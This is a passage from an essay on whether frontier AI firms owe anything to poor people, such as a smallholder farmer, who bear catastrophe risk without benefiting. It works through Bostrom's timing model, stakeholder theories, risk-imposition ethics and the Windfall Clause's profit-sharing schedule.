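In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that building it kills everyone at once. Building it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

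which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. They have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, despite being younger, because they die earlier. So someone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off should want superintelligence sooner than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

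If Bostrom is right, a firm that slows down for the farmer's sake is mistaken about what is good for her. However, his model assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life, and whether the farmer has reason to want the risk taken depends mostly on whether she would get it too. He acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but puts this outside the scope of his paper.

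### How likely the gains must be to reach her

Suppose the farmer gains 50 if AI's benefits reach her and loses 100 in a catastrophe. Let *q* be the chance that the benefits reach her if there is no catastrophe. The break-even formula from the farmer's earlier case then needs only one change, which is to multiply her benefit by *q*. She comes out even when

q = pL / ((1 − p)b).

If the risk *p* is 1%, this is 1 / (0.99 × 50), or about 2%. At a risk of 10%, it is 10 / (0.9 × 50), or about 22%.

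For an average person with 40 years left to lose, a gain half as large as the loss is 20 extra years. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, the gain is 1,360 years, and the farmer would need only a 0.03% chance of receiving it at the lower risk and a 0.33% chance at the higher one.

That result depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as highly as the first. A woman who wants above all to see her children grow up may care little about living to the year 3000. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In some versions of his model, he gives later years less weight, which generally makes it better to wait longer.

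The farmer's chance of benefiting from advanced AI is probably above 2%. Combination drugs for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and by 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, although millions needed them. Most Africans with HIV now get treatment. If the farmer had been a child in 1996, she would have had a good chance of living long enough to benefit, but someone already ill would probably have died first. It is much harder to say whether her chance with AI is above 22%, because the benefits would have to spread widely within her lifetime.

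### Reasons to think the gains may pass her by

A late gain would still help her, but AI could also leave her worse off than before, even without a catastrophe. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) expect AI systems to make more and more of the decisions about loans, insurance, contracts and government programs. Such systems work best with people who are "machine-legible", meaning they have a stable identity, traceable transactions and output that software can measure and compare. A smallholder who sells maize for cash at a roadside market has few or none of these.

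Suppose a lender's software turns down a maize farmer because it has no record of her. Without the loan, she buys less fertilizer and sells less maize, so she leaves even fewer records and the next lender turns her down too. The World Bank's 4.5% offers her only limited comfort because it counts jobs that software might take over, which leaves out people who keep their jobs but whom software might ignore.

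Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures for the Global South. In the best, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where a person lives. In the worst, rich countries no longer need poor countries' workers or markets and want only their land and minerals. They think the most likely future is a harsher version of the present, in which well-connected people in poor countries do well and the rest slowly lose their place in the economy.

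They present this as a hypothesis and don't test it. AI can also make people more visible. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to find poor people and send them cash. The World Bank is less hopeful about a similar approach in Bangladesh, calling the approach "not yet a solution" for identifying people who need assistance. Both methods would miss a farmer without a phone.

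Governments can also use public money to spread the gains to people who don't use AI, but the economist Kenneth Rogoff has pointed out that some countries have no AI profits to tax. The German government can tax companies that profit from AI and retrain the translator if she loses her work. The farmer's government can't tax a company in California that has no customers in her district. Tadepalli has also warned, much as Abungu and colleagues do, that AI could end growth led by exported services. The World Bank agrees that countries with many call centers and back offices already face growing pressure.

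Such losses raise the threshold. Suppose lost credit and lost family wages leave her worse off by 5, whether or not AI's larger benefits ever reach her. The risk would then be worth taking for her only if those benefits had at least a 12% chance of reaching her at a 1% risk of catastrophe, or a 32% chance at a 10% risk. These numbers are as invented as the others, but they show that when the danger of catastrophe is small, a modest economic loss can matter more to her than that danger.

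### If the alternative is slower AI

All of these thresholds use a world without AI as the baseline. If the baseline is slower and safer AI, the farmer needs to know how much a delay would reduce the danger and what she would lose by waiting.

Suppose the risk is 10% if firms go as fast as they can. A delay of a few years lowers it to 9% but reduces the gain from 50 to 45, because some of the benefits come too late to be useful. The loss in a catastrophe is still 100. Here are the expected results for three people who differ only in how likely they are to gain.

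| Chance that the gains reach the person | Fast AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −5.5 | −4.9 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 30.5 | 27.9 |

Someone like the farmer, with a 10% chance of receiving the benefits, does better with the delay, although she expects to lose either way. The other two do better if firms hurry. Delay becomes better when the chance falls below about 25%, because the extra safety is then worth more than the benefits lost by waiting, which the person would probably never have received.

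This runs against Bostrom's suggestion that the poor should want an earlier launch. He is right that waiting is more dangerous for people who may die soon. If the farmer loses a fifth of the gain to the delay instead of a tenth, because she is older or in worse health, the dividing line falls from 25% to about 12%. But a person who is unlikely to receive the gains has little to lose by waiting. Poor people are often in both situations, and which matters more depends on how widely the benefits would spread.

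A more effective delay would remove the conflict. If it lowered the risk from 10% to 6% and the loss from waiting stayed the same, even someone certain to receive the gains would do slightly better by waiting (36.3 against 35).

Bostrom's own results allow for such a delay. In most of his cases the best wait is at most a few years, and it is longer when the initial risk is high. He also thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal, because researchers learn the most about safety once they can test the actual system. For many of his assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The farmer would lose very little from such a pause, but it might be hard to carry out, since a firm that has just built an extremely valuable product would have to leave it unused while its rivals catch up. Bostrom also warns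 that a badly designed pause could push the work toward less careful developers or into secret military programs.

Another difficulty with the comparison to surgery is that a surgeon normally asks the patient first. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though like Hansson he doesn't want to give everyone a veto. He also doubts that people care mainly about their own years of life. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader likewise points out that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Someone replying agrees, but adds that concern for children favors waiting while concern for aging parents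 favors speed.

Under Häggström's rule, people outside the rich countries would decide the matter. The World Bank counts about 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, which is more than four-fifths of humanity. A majority could still outvote the farmer, since an office worker in Shanghai is much more likely to gain from AI than she is.

### What governments and researchers ask for

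Nobody has held such a vote, so the nearest substitute is what governments and researchers from these countries have said. In the UN debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI. That shows widespread interest among governments, but the total counts a delegation that wants cheaper chips the same as one that wants a halt to frontier development.

Many of the demands are for access to AI. The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Ethiopia, issued a statement devoted to AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. It called for wider access, help for developing countries to build their own skills and infrastructure, and a central role for the UN. BRICS took up AI again in its later New Delhi declaration. But China has several of the world's leading AI companies, so it helps create the risk as well as asking others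 to share the benefits.

Other demands concern harm that is happening now. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by a group of researchers and practitioners from Africa, divides the dangers into immediate ones and remote, potentially catastrophic ones, and gives many examples of immediate dangers. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions.

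Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states they assessed had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country had an institute devoted to AI safety. They propose five steps:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
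- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union

None of the five would require a frontier firm to slow down. But Segun and colleagues think the risks of frontier AI are universal and want Africans to take part in decisions about them. An institute with its own experts would make it easier for African governments to object to a particular risk. Segun and colleagues also worry that a narrow focus on technical safety will crowd out problems such as lost jobs. A firm could prevent a catastrophe without doing anything about the cameras in Kampala.

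There are also calls for restraint. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, presented a call for "red lines" at the UN. Its signatories, from both rich and poor countries, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The call shows that some people from poorer countries don't see AI safety as a rich country's concern, though it wasn't a position of the Global South.

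The three demands are mostly compatible. A health minister could want today's diagnostic tools for her clinics, a ban on police use of facial recognition, and a delay before anyone builds superintelligence. So a firm can't cite a request for access as evidence that poorer countries want faster AI development, because the request may well be for tools that already exist.

Governments may also want things that their poorest citizens don't. A data center brings investment and prestige, even if a poor farmer never uses it. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion data center campus in Kenya, and nearly half of Africa's data centers are in three countries. A president who expects to lose the next election may value AI for surveillance. On the other hand, a government can know things about the danger that the farmer has had no chance to learn, and in a working democracy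 she can at least vote against that government. Researchers who speak for the region were not elected to do so, although they may be freer to criticize.

### What surveys can tell

Surveys give more direct evidence of what ordinary people think. In a survey the UN Development Programme published in 2025, about 70% of respondents in countries with low or medium levels of development expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. This is some evidence that many people in poorer countries hope to gain from AI. But Microsoft's usage figures suggest that far fewer people in these countries use AI, so some respondents were probably too optimistic, or better connected than their neighbors.

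In 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria but no low-income countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The 2021 World Risk Poll included some low-income countries. Worldwide, more of its respondents expected AI mostly to help than mostly to harm, but the poll was taken before ChatGPT, when few of them could have used a chatbot.

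We can't tell from people's hope for better schools or higher productivity what chance of catastrophe they would accept to get them. To find out, pollsters would have to describe the danger and ask people to choose between faster AI and a safer delay. They would also need to reach people without phones, whom many polls miss. In Pew's survey, only 12% of adults in Kenya and 14% in India had heard a lot about AI. If a farmer has never heard of AI, no one can count her silence as support for taking the risk or opposition to it.

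## Whether bearing risk without benefit strengthens a claim on the firm

If a company spills acid into a river, the people who fish downstream have a claim on it even if they have never heard of it. So the farmer's silence about AI doesn't settle what a frontier firm owes her. Since she gets nothing from AI, the firm might even owe her more than it owes its customers.

We can test this by comparing her with someone who differs from her in only one way. Suppose the man on the next plot grows the same maize, earns about as much and lives just as far from a hospital, but pays a few dollars a month for a frontier firm's chatbot. It identifies leaf diseases from his photographs and helps him bargain with buyers. An engineered pandemic would be as likely to kill him as her. Does the firm owe her anything that it doesn't owe him?

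That depends partly on what "owing more" means. We can ask whether someone has a claim, what it is a claim to, and how much it weighs against other claims. Suppose a bakery's van crushes a parked bicycle and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The bicycle's owner has a claim to a new bicycle, and the pedestrian has a claim to medical costs and lost wages. If the bakery can't pay for everything, the pedestrian's claim comes first. Similarly, both neighbors could have claims on the firm, but to different things, or to the same thing with different weight.

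### Two accounts of who has a stake

Both neighbors are stakeholders under Max Clarkson's definition, because the firm exposes them to a danger they didn't choose. The man who subscribes to the chatbot chose to risk only a few dollars.

Greenwood and Van Buren (2009) explain in *Corporate social accounting as stakeholder risk management* that Clarkson distinguished having something at risk from having a claim, and thought that only the first makes someone a stakeholder. On this view, the farmer is a stakeholder although she demands nothing, and a protester with nothing at risk could make demands on the firm without being one.

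Greenwood and Van Buren are especially concerned with "dependent stakeholders", whose claims are legitimate and urgent but who have little power to press them. They may be unaware of a danger, unable to estimate it, unable to understand the information about it or without the means to act on it. Others know enough but have no real choice. Parts suppliers in Australia, for example, disliked the way Toyota rated them but believed they had to accept the ratings or lose their contracts. The farmer is clearly dependent in this sense. So is her neighbor, who could ask his chatbot about the danger but couldn't do much with the answer.

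In *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory* (2004), the business ethicist Robert Phillips bases an organization's duty of fairness on the benefits it has voluntarily accepted, not on what people stand to lose. He counts at least the groups that provided those benefits as stakeholders. He adapts this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Suppose ten households dig out an irrigation ditch every spring, and an eleventh uses the water but never digs. The eleventh owes the others something, even though it never signed an agreement. In the same way, an AI firm that takes the neighbor's money owes him fair treatment, but it has taken no money or help from the farmer.

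Phillips also recognizes "derivative" stakeholders, such as competitors and journalists, who deserve a manager's attention because they can help or harm the firm. The farmer can do neither, so on his account she is not a stakeholder at all. In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, he argues that it is vital for some people not to be stakeholders, because the term is empty if it applies to everyone. An AI catastrophe could reach everyone, so Clarkson's definition would make everyone a stakeholder. Phillips also thinks a group's voice in decisions and share of the value should increase with its contribution. An investor would then have more say than the neighbor, and the farmer would have none.

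On Phillips's account, the firm owes the farmer less because she contributes nothing to it. This reverses the intuition that it owes her more because she gets nothing from it. She neither contributes nor benefits because she has no dealings with the firm. People who sympathize with her compare her risks with her benefits, while Phillips compares what people give the firm with what it gives them in return.

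However, Phillips is describing special duties, like those a restaurant has to its diners but not to people who eat at home. The restaurant still has a duty not to burn down the house next door. Phillips stresses that many moral duties exist apart from those to stakeholders. For example, he doesn't count the natural environment as a stakeholder, but he thinks a firm may still have a duty not to harm it unnecessarily. So an AI firm can't use his theory to show that it may endanger the farmer. His theory implies only that she lacks the special claims of a contributor, such as a share of the value and a voice in management.

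In *Regarding Marginal Stakeholders*, Gibson (2017) objects to leaving such people out. He uses "marginal stakeholders" for people who are affected by a firm but have no influence over it and no prospect of gaining any. Other theorists assume that advocates with more leverage will protect them, or that an appeal to human rights will be enough. Gibson replies that firms sometimes benefit while identifiable people suffer in places where nobody respects their rights and the law gives them no real remedy.

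The farmer has no obvious court to go to, but she isn't part of an identifiable group in the way that the villagers beside a mine are. It is also less obvious that the firm benefits at her expense. Arguably it does, because insuring the whole world against a catastrophe would cost an enormous sum, which the firm saves by leaving the danger with people like her. She never offered the firm this saving, so it isn't a contribution in Phillips's sense. But it would be strange if her claim were weaker because she never agreed to help, since someone who takes a goat without asking owes its owner more than someone who received it as a gift.

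### People who help to make AI

Some people contribute to AI but gain little from it, and Phillips's theory supports their claims much better than it supports the farmer's. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, mentions the mental strain of screening disturbing online content, and the industrial accidents that threaten people in developing economies who mine minerals or build smartphone components. AI firms depend on similar work.

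Suppose the farmer's cousin in Nairobi labels violent text so that a chatbot learns not to produce it. The firm has accepted her work, so it owes her fair pay and some voice in how she does the job. It would owe her these things even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, and paying her properly wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. Greenwood and Van Buren point out that low-wage workers often face contracts they can't change, poor information about the dangers of the job, and pay that doesn't match their contribution. Her claim as a worker therefore has a different basis from her claim as someone a catastrophe could kill, and she can have both.

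A miner's connection to the firm is less direct. He works for a mining company, and several other companies handle the metal before it ends up in an AI firm's computers. But Phillips, Barney and colleagues observe in *Stakeholder Theory* that large companies increasingly dictate where their suppliers get raw materials and how they treat their workers. A company that can make such demands can't easily dismiss the miner as somebody else's responsibility.

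The case of data is harder for Phillips. A firm that trains a model on a poet's work without asking her has voluntarily accepted a benefit that she didn't voluntarily give. Phillips leaves out the natural environment partly because it makes no voluntary contribution. In *If Fairness is the Problem, Is Consent the Solution?*, Van Buren (2001) proposes combining fairness with consent, which may suit the poet better because her complaint is that the firm didn't ask her.

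### What the Clarkson Principles ask of managers

Clarkson's definition leaves open what a firm owes the people it endangers, but a set of rules that bears his name is more specific. The rules grew out of four conferences at the University of Toronto between 1993 and 1998, according to Value Based Management's *Principles of Stakeholder Management*. Three of the seven rules in the Clarkson Centre's *Principles of Stakeholder Management* (1999) matter most for the two neighbors. In shortened form:

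- *Principle 4*: Managers should try to distribute the benefits and burdens of the company's activity fairly among stakeholders, taking into account their risks and vulnerabilities.
- *Principle 5*: Managers should work with other organizations, public and private, to minimize risks and harms, and should see that people receive appropriate compensation for those that no one can avoid.
- *Principle 6*: Managers should entirely avoid activities that might jeopardize inalienable human rights, such as the right to life. They should also avoid risks that, if clearly understood, "would be patently unacceptable to relevant stakeholders".

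Principle 4 seems to favor the farmer, who has a burden and no benefit. But under the same principle, managers should also recognize that efforts and rewards depend on each other, which seems to favor the neighbor, whose payments help fund the firm. Suppose the firm can afford to offer free crop insurance to only one of them. The farmer's case looks stronger, since she has received nothing for bearing the danger and the neighbor already gets a chatbot for his payments, but the principle doesn't rank the two considerations.

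If managers took the first part of Principle 6 literally, it would prohibit almost everything, because even delivering bread by van might kill someone. The part about unacceptable risks is more useful. It protects people who have never heard of AI, because it depends on what they would think if they understood the danger. It also makes the farmer's lack of benefit relevant. Her neighbor might accept a small risk in order to use his chatbot, but she would have no reason to accept the same risk. If a firm must avoid every risk that any relevant stakeholder would find unacceptable, it must avoid the risks the farmer would reject, even if her neighbor would accept them.

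A firm could get around this by saying that the risk isn't "patently" unacceptable, since informed people disagree about how large it is, or that the farmer isn't a "relevant" stakeholder. The drafters may have had closer relationships in mind, because under Principle 2, managers should discuss the risks that stakeholders assume "because of their involvement with the corporation", and the farmer has no such involvement. Value Based Management describes the rules as "meta-principles", from which managers should develop more specific ones, so a firm could endorse all seven and change very little.

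Cohen (2019), in *The problem of imposing risk and the procedural dimension of stakeholder management*, thinks only people's consent could justify a company in endangering them, and that it isn't enough to ask what they would accept. He discusses a teaching case about Caprica Energy, a fictional company with three possible drilling sites. Students are supposed to balance the company's profits against the potential harm to people living near each site, but Cohen asks what gives it the right to endanger them at all.

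If Cohen's rule covered frontier AI, the firm would need consent from both the farmer and her neighbor, and a single refusal could block the project. But the rule may not carry over. Caprica could hold a meeting in each of three towns and choose the one that agreed, while an AI firm can't limit the risk to a community that consents. Cohen also explains what is wrong in such cases partly by the "directedness" of the risk. If he means that the company picks out a particular community to endanger, an AI firm doesn't do this, because it endangers everyone.

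### Taking part, and caution on behalf of the vulnerable

Jonker's paper, which appeared in the *African Journal of Business Ethics*, proposes something less strict than consent. It concerns companies and aid agencies that make risky decisions in developing economies, such as where to build a dam. Jonker defends two constraints on them:

- *The Participation Principle*: people have reason to take part in a decision to the extent that it puts them at risk, provided that they can practicably take part and that doing so makes the decision properly responsive to their attitudes to risk.
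- *The Vulnerability Veto*: if everything else is equal, a decision-maker should reject an option that puts vulnerable people at risk in favor of one that puts them at less risk.

Jonker's argument starts from the fact that people reasonably differ about risk. Standard decision theory treats a certain gain of one unit as equal to a 50% chance of two. But many people buy insurance although it costs more than they can expect to get back, and many gamble. Jonker gives the example of a man who must get into a locked house to save someone from choking. He can kick the door down, or he can blow it open with explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning down the house. The expected cost to the owner might be the same either way. Most owners would still care a great deal which he chose, because the explosives could leave them homeless.

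Jonker next argues that people have an interest in autonomy, or directing their own lives, which includes deciding how much danger to accept and for what. Someone who imposes a risk on another person should therefore respond to her attitude to risk, not to his own or to an average.

Whoever makes the decision can't simply guess how the people at risk feel about taking risks, because there is too little evidence that people in poor countries are more cautious than people in rich ones. Asking them doesn't always work either, because a worker who needs a factory job may pretend to be more willing to take risks than she is. Some decisions also change people so much that their earlier attitudes are a poor guide, as when a farm worker moves to the city. Jonker therefore thinks the people at risk should help make the decision.

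The Vulnerability Veto is for cases where they can't take part, or where the process would be unreliable. It gives special protection to poor people because a single bad year can trap them in poverty for good. Despite its name, it is closer to a tiebreaker than a veto. Suppose a firm can release a model now or after three more months of tests. If it releases the model now, each household in the village has a 90% chance of gaining $50 and a 10% chance of losing $150, because criminals might use the model to empty mobile-money accounts. The expected gain is

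0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $150 = $30.

If releasing after the tests brings each household a certain $30, the firm must wait, because the expected gain is the same as from an early release and nobody can lose $150. But if the possible gain from an early release is $60, its expected gain rises to $39, and the veto no longer determines whether the firm must wait. Jonker does not say how much extra gain would justify the extra danger.

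Frontier firms usually claim that moving faster has larger expected benefits, so the veto would seldom stop them. It would still rule out dangers that a firm could remove without making anyone else worse off, and there may be quite a few. It also protects the farmer and her neighbor equally because they are equally poor, while a rich novelist who gets nothing from AI couldn't appeal to it.

The Participation Principle doesn't depend on benefit either, so the neighbors have equal reason to take part. Jonker worries most about what he calls choice displacement, where one party controls a decision that matters more to another. For instance, a factory owner decides whether to build a second emergency exit, although the workers are the ones who might burn. An AI firm's chief executive is in a similar position, unless the danger is extinction, which would kill him too.

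A firm can't meet with eight billion people, but it could consult a sample of them or their representatives. The farmer has no product to lose, so she might answer more honestly than her neighbor, who may play down his fears to keep the chatbot, much as the worker does to get the factory job. She wouldn't necessarily be better informed, though, and advanced AI could change her life in ways that neither she nor the firm can foresee.

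### What the firm could say in reply

The neighbor's claim to safety is as good as the farmer's, even if the firm argues that he accepted the danger when he accepted its terms of use. Like the translator, he agreed to pay for a chatbot, not to risk a catastrophe. His contract was also take-it-or-leave-it, and Greenwood and Van Buren warn that such contracts undermine the idea that an exchange is voluntary.

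The firm might say that someone who refuses AI has only herself to blame for missing the benefits. Jonker uses an example that Amartya Sen made familiar. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally hungry, but only the first could choose to eat. The novelist who refuses chatbots is like the person fasting and the farmer is like the person starving, so the farmer has a better claim to access or to a share of the gains. The novelist can still object to the danger, just as someone who never flies can object to the danger of living under a flight path.

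A claim to safety can guide a manager's decisions even if billions of people have it. Another reply, which grows out of Phillips's worry about an empty term, denies this. The reply is right about rankings, since a claim that everyone has can't determine whose email to answer first. But a driver owes care to every pedestrian without knowing their names, and this duty clearly rules out driving drunk. A firm can likewise respect billions of claims to safety by taking one precaution that protects everyone. Claims to money are different because each payment goes to one person. Giving everyone on Earth one dollar would cost about $8 billion.

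The firm could also say that protecting the public is a job for governments. This is partly right, because governments can tax, make rules that bind every company and answer to voters. They are better placed than a firm to decide how to distribute the gains, for example. But the farmer's government has no power over a company in California, and the US government doesn't answer to her. When it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, its order distinguished between people by nationality. The firm also has its own duty not to endanger people, even if no government enforces it. Under Principle 5 of the Clarkson Centre's rules, managers should cooperate with public bodies rather than wait for them, which seems sensible here.

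### Five claims and four people

The table below gives the claims that an investor, a user (the neighbor), a refuser (the novelist) and an excluded person (the farmer) have on a frontier firm. "Full" means a person's claim is as good as anyone else's.

| Claim to | Investor | User | Refuser | Excluded person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| A justification | Full; his profit can be part of it | Full; the chatbot can be part of it | Full; only indirect gains can be part of it | Full; the firm can't cite any benefit to her |
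| Compensation for harm | Full, except for losses on his shares | Full | Full | Full |
| A share of the gains | Has one already | Weak | Moderate | Strongest, but disputed |
| A say | Full, and partly met | Full, but barely met | Full, and met only through politics | Full, and not met at all |

*Lower risk.* Lack of benefit makes no difference to this claim, because it rests on what a person could lose, and all four could lose their lives. The investor's claim is the most doubtful, since he helped to pay for the danger. He may be in a poor position to complain, like someone who invests in a fireworks warehouse on his own street. But selling his shares would make him no safer, and his life still counts. A firm that makes its models safer protects everyone at once, so it rarely has to choose among them. When it does, such as when deciding who gets scarce vaccines first, vulnerability matters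 more than benefit. If the novelist lives near a good hospital, the farmer and her neighbor should then come before her.

The firm owes all four a justification for endangering them, but it can't give them all the same one. It can tell the investor about his profit and the neighbor about his healthier maize. It can mention to the novelist the bank that uses AI to stop fraud, but not the chatbot she turned down. It can only tell the farmer what other people will gain, or how many lives it expects to save. The farmer's claim to a justification is no stronger than her neighbor's, but it is harder to satisfy. This is probably the most important difference her lack of benefit makes.

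*Compensation for harm.* If criminals use a frontier model to steal $80 from each neighbor's mobile-money account, and the firm is responsible, it owes each neighbor $80. It couldn't fairly deduct the value of the leaf-disease advice from the payment to the neighbor who received it, just as a bus company can't pay an injured pedestrian less because he has a season ticket. The novelist has the same claim if the thieves empty her account, though the farmer and her neighbor would need the money sooner. The investor also has a claim for stolen savings, but not for a fall in his share price, because he accepted that risk in return for a chance of profit. Davis and Van Buren (2007), in *Stakeholder Risk as Experienced by Non-Shareholder Stakeholders*, distinguish shareholders from other stakeholders by the nature of their risks and by how well they can notice them, avoid them and get compensation.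 An investor can generally do all three with a financial risk, but he is hardly better off than anyone else in a pandemic.

The farmer's lack of benefit matters most when the claim is for a share of the gains. The investor has a share by contract. The neighbor paid for a product and received it, and if it is worth more to him than it costs, he already has some of the gains. The novelist chose to go without the product, but she did not refuse payment for bearing the danger, because no one offered it. She probably gains indirectly, which makes her claim weaker than the farmer's. The farmer bears the danger, gets nothing for it and never had the chance to refuse. Phillips would reply that the farmer has contributed nothing. That objection is good if a share of the gains is a reward for contributing, but weak if the share is given in return for bearing the danger.

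If a person's claim to a say in the firm's decisions depends on how much danger she is in, all four have about the same claim in the case of extinction. Phillips would disagree and give the investor the largest say. The investor can vote as a shareholder, the novelist may have a vote in a country that regulates the firm, and the neighbor can cancel his subscription, but the farmer has no such influence. If a firm consults outsiders, it should start with people like her, because they have no other way to influence it. Her neighbor should come soon after, since his subscription of a few dollars a month gives him very little influence.

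## Whether a share of the gains would answer the claim

The farmer gets nothing in return for the risk she bears, so the obvious remedy is to compensate her. A frontier firm could pay her, hold shares for her, or fund her local clinic. Whether this would settle her complaint depends on how much she gets, when she gets it and who sets the terms.

The answer also depends on whether anyone actually pays. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its tariffs on imported grain. Bread became cheaper and landlords lost income, but the government could have taxed the winners, compensated the landlords and left everyone better off. Kaldor thought that whether it should have done so was a political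 question that economists couldn't answer.

Frontier AI passes this test in the earlier example with a 1% risk, but passing doesn't mean that anyone pays the farmer. If anything, it makes the firm's position more awkward, because it shows that the winners can afford to compensate her.

### Ways to pass on the gains

The most direct form is cash. The firm gives part of its profits to an organization that finds recipients and pays them. The charity GiveDirectly already pays people this way in several African countries, mostly by mobile money. A program can include people who are offline by supplying a basic phone or paying them in person. The farmer would probably buy fertilizer before a chatbot subscription, and Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that recipients may value money more than goods of the same cost,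 because they can spend it as they like.

A firm could also put shares into a trust, which would pass on the dividends or sell some shares and distribute the proceeds. The farmer wouldn't need to know what a share is, so this can reach her just as effectively as cash can. The trust's wealth would grow with the industry's, which is useful if the industry's success also puts people out of work. But fast-growing companies often pay no dividends for years, during which the trust would have nothing to hand out unless it sold shares.

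Free or cheap access is the way of sharing the gains that suits firms best. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues estimate that a year's subscription cost at least 20% of the average person's annual income in low-income countries. Free access would help a student in Lagos, but it would not help the farmer unless her son has a phone and a signal.

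The remaining option is to deliver services through clinics, schools or farm advisers. The firm gives them a tool, and ideally money, and they use the tool on behalf of people who never touch it themselves. The AI Consult tool in Nairobi worked this way. This approach can reach someone who is offline, but only if there is a clinic or school near enough to use.

### What the Windfall Clause would pay

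Under the best-known plan for sharing profits, described in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a firm would sign a contract now, promising to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) object to a future in which a few companies take the profits, partly because humanity at large will have borne the risk. That is close to the farmer's complaint. Other reasons for sharing profits would leave her out. *Democratising AI* (2023), for example, mentions compensating people for the labor and creativity behind AI models, but she has probably never written anything that a firm trained a model on.

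What a firm owes in a given year depends on its profit before income tax, as a share of everything the world produces that year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of 1% of world output or more as a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
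| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm's profit is 2% of world output. In round numbers, the world produces $120 trillion a year, so the profit is $2.4 trillion. The firm owes:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion

The total is $250.8 billion, about a tenth of the profit. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $31 each for the year. If the profit were 1% of world output, each person would get $1.32, and if it were 10%, each would get about $265.

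An equal share for everyone may not be the best use of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether poorer countries should get more. If the whole $250.8 billion went to the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $360 a year.

Whether $31 is enough to make up for the danger depends on the size of the risk. Economists often value small risks of death by looking at how much money people accept to take them, for example in dangerous jobs. A rule of thumb for poorer countries is to multiply the risk by about 100 times a person's yearly income. For a farmer who earns $600 a year, an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death in a given year would then be worth $6, and a 1% risk would be worth $600. By this measure, $31 is more than enough for the smaller risk but far too little for the larger one.

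US government agencies value a life at about $13 million, so they would value the same 1 in 10,000 risk at about $1,300. The farmer's price is lower only because she is poor and would settle for less, which is an ugly feature of the method. A company that relied on the Kaldor-Hicks test could therefore pass it most cheaply by endangering poor people. The rule of thumb also covers only her own death, while extinction would kill her children and everyone she knows.

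### How likely the money is

O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned 1% of world output. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% that year. In its 2025 financial year, Apple made about $133 billion before tax, which would put it just inside the bracket with a 1% rate. It would have owed roughly $130 million, less than two cents per person worldwide.

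AI firms may never get much further if competition keeps their prices down. Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept only 2.2% of the value they created. At that rate, an AI firm would have to create value equal to about 45% of world output before it entered the 20% bracket. A firm that makes a loss owes nothing, even if its models are dangerous.

The low odds are partly deliberate, because they make the contract legal. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, so they can't just give away a fortune. But courts judge a decision by its expected cost when it was made. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but this didn't make them unreasonable in 2005.

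They also estimate what signing would cost. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. If the firm discounts future money by 10% a year, the promise costs it $649 million today. That is about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

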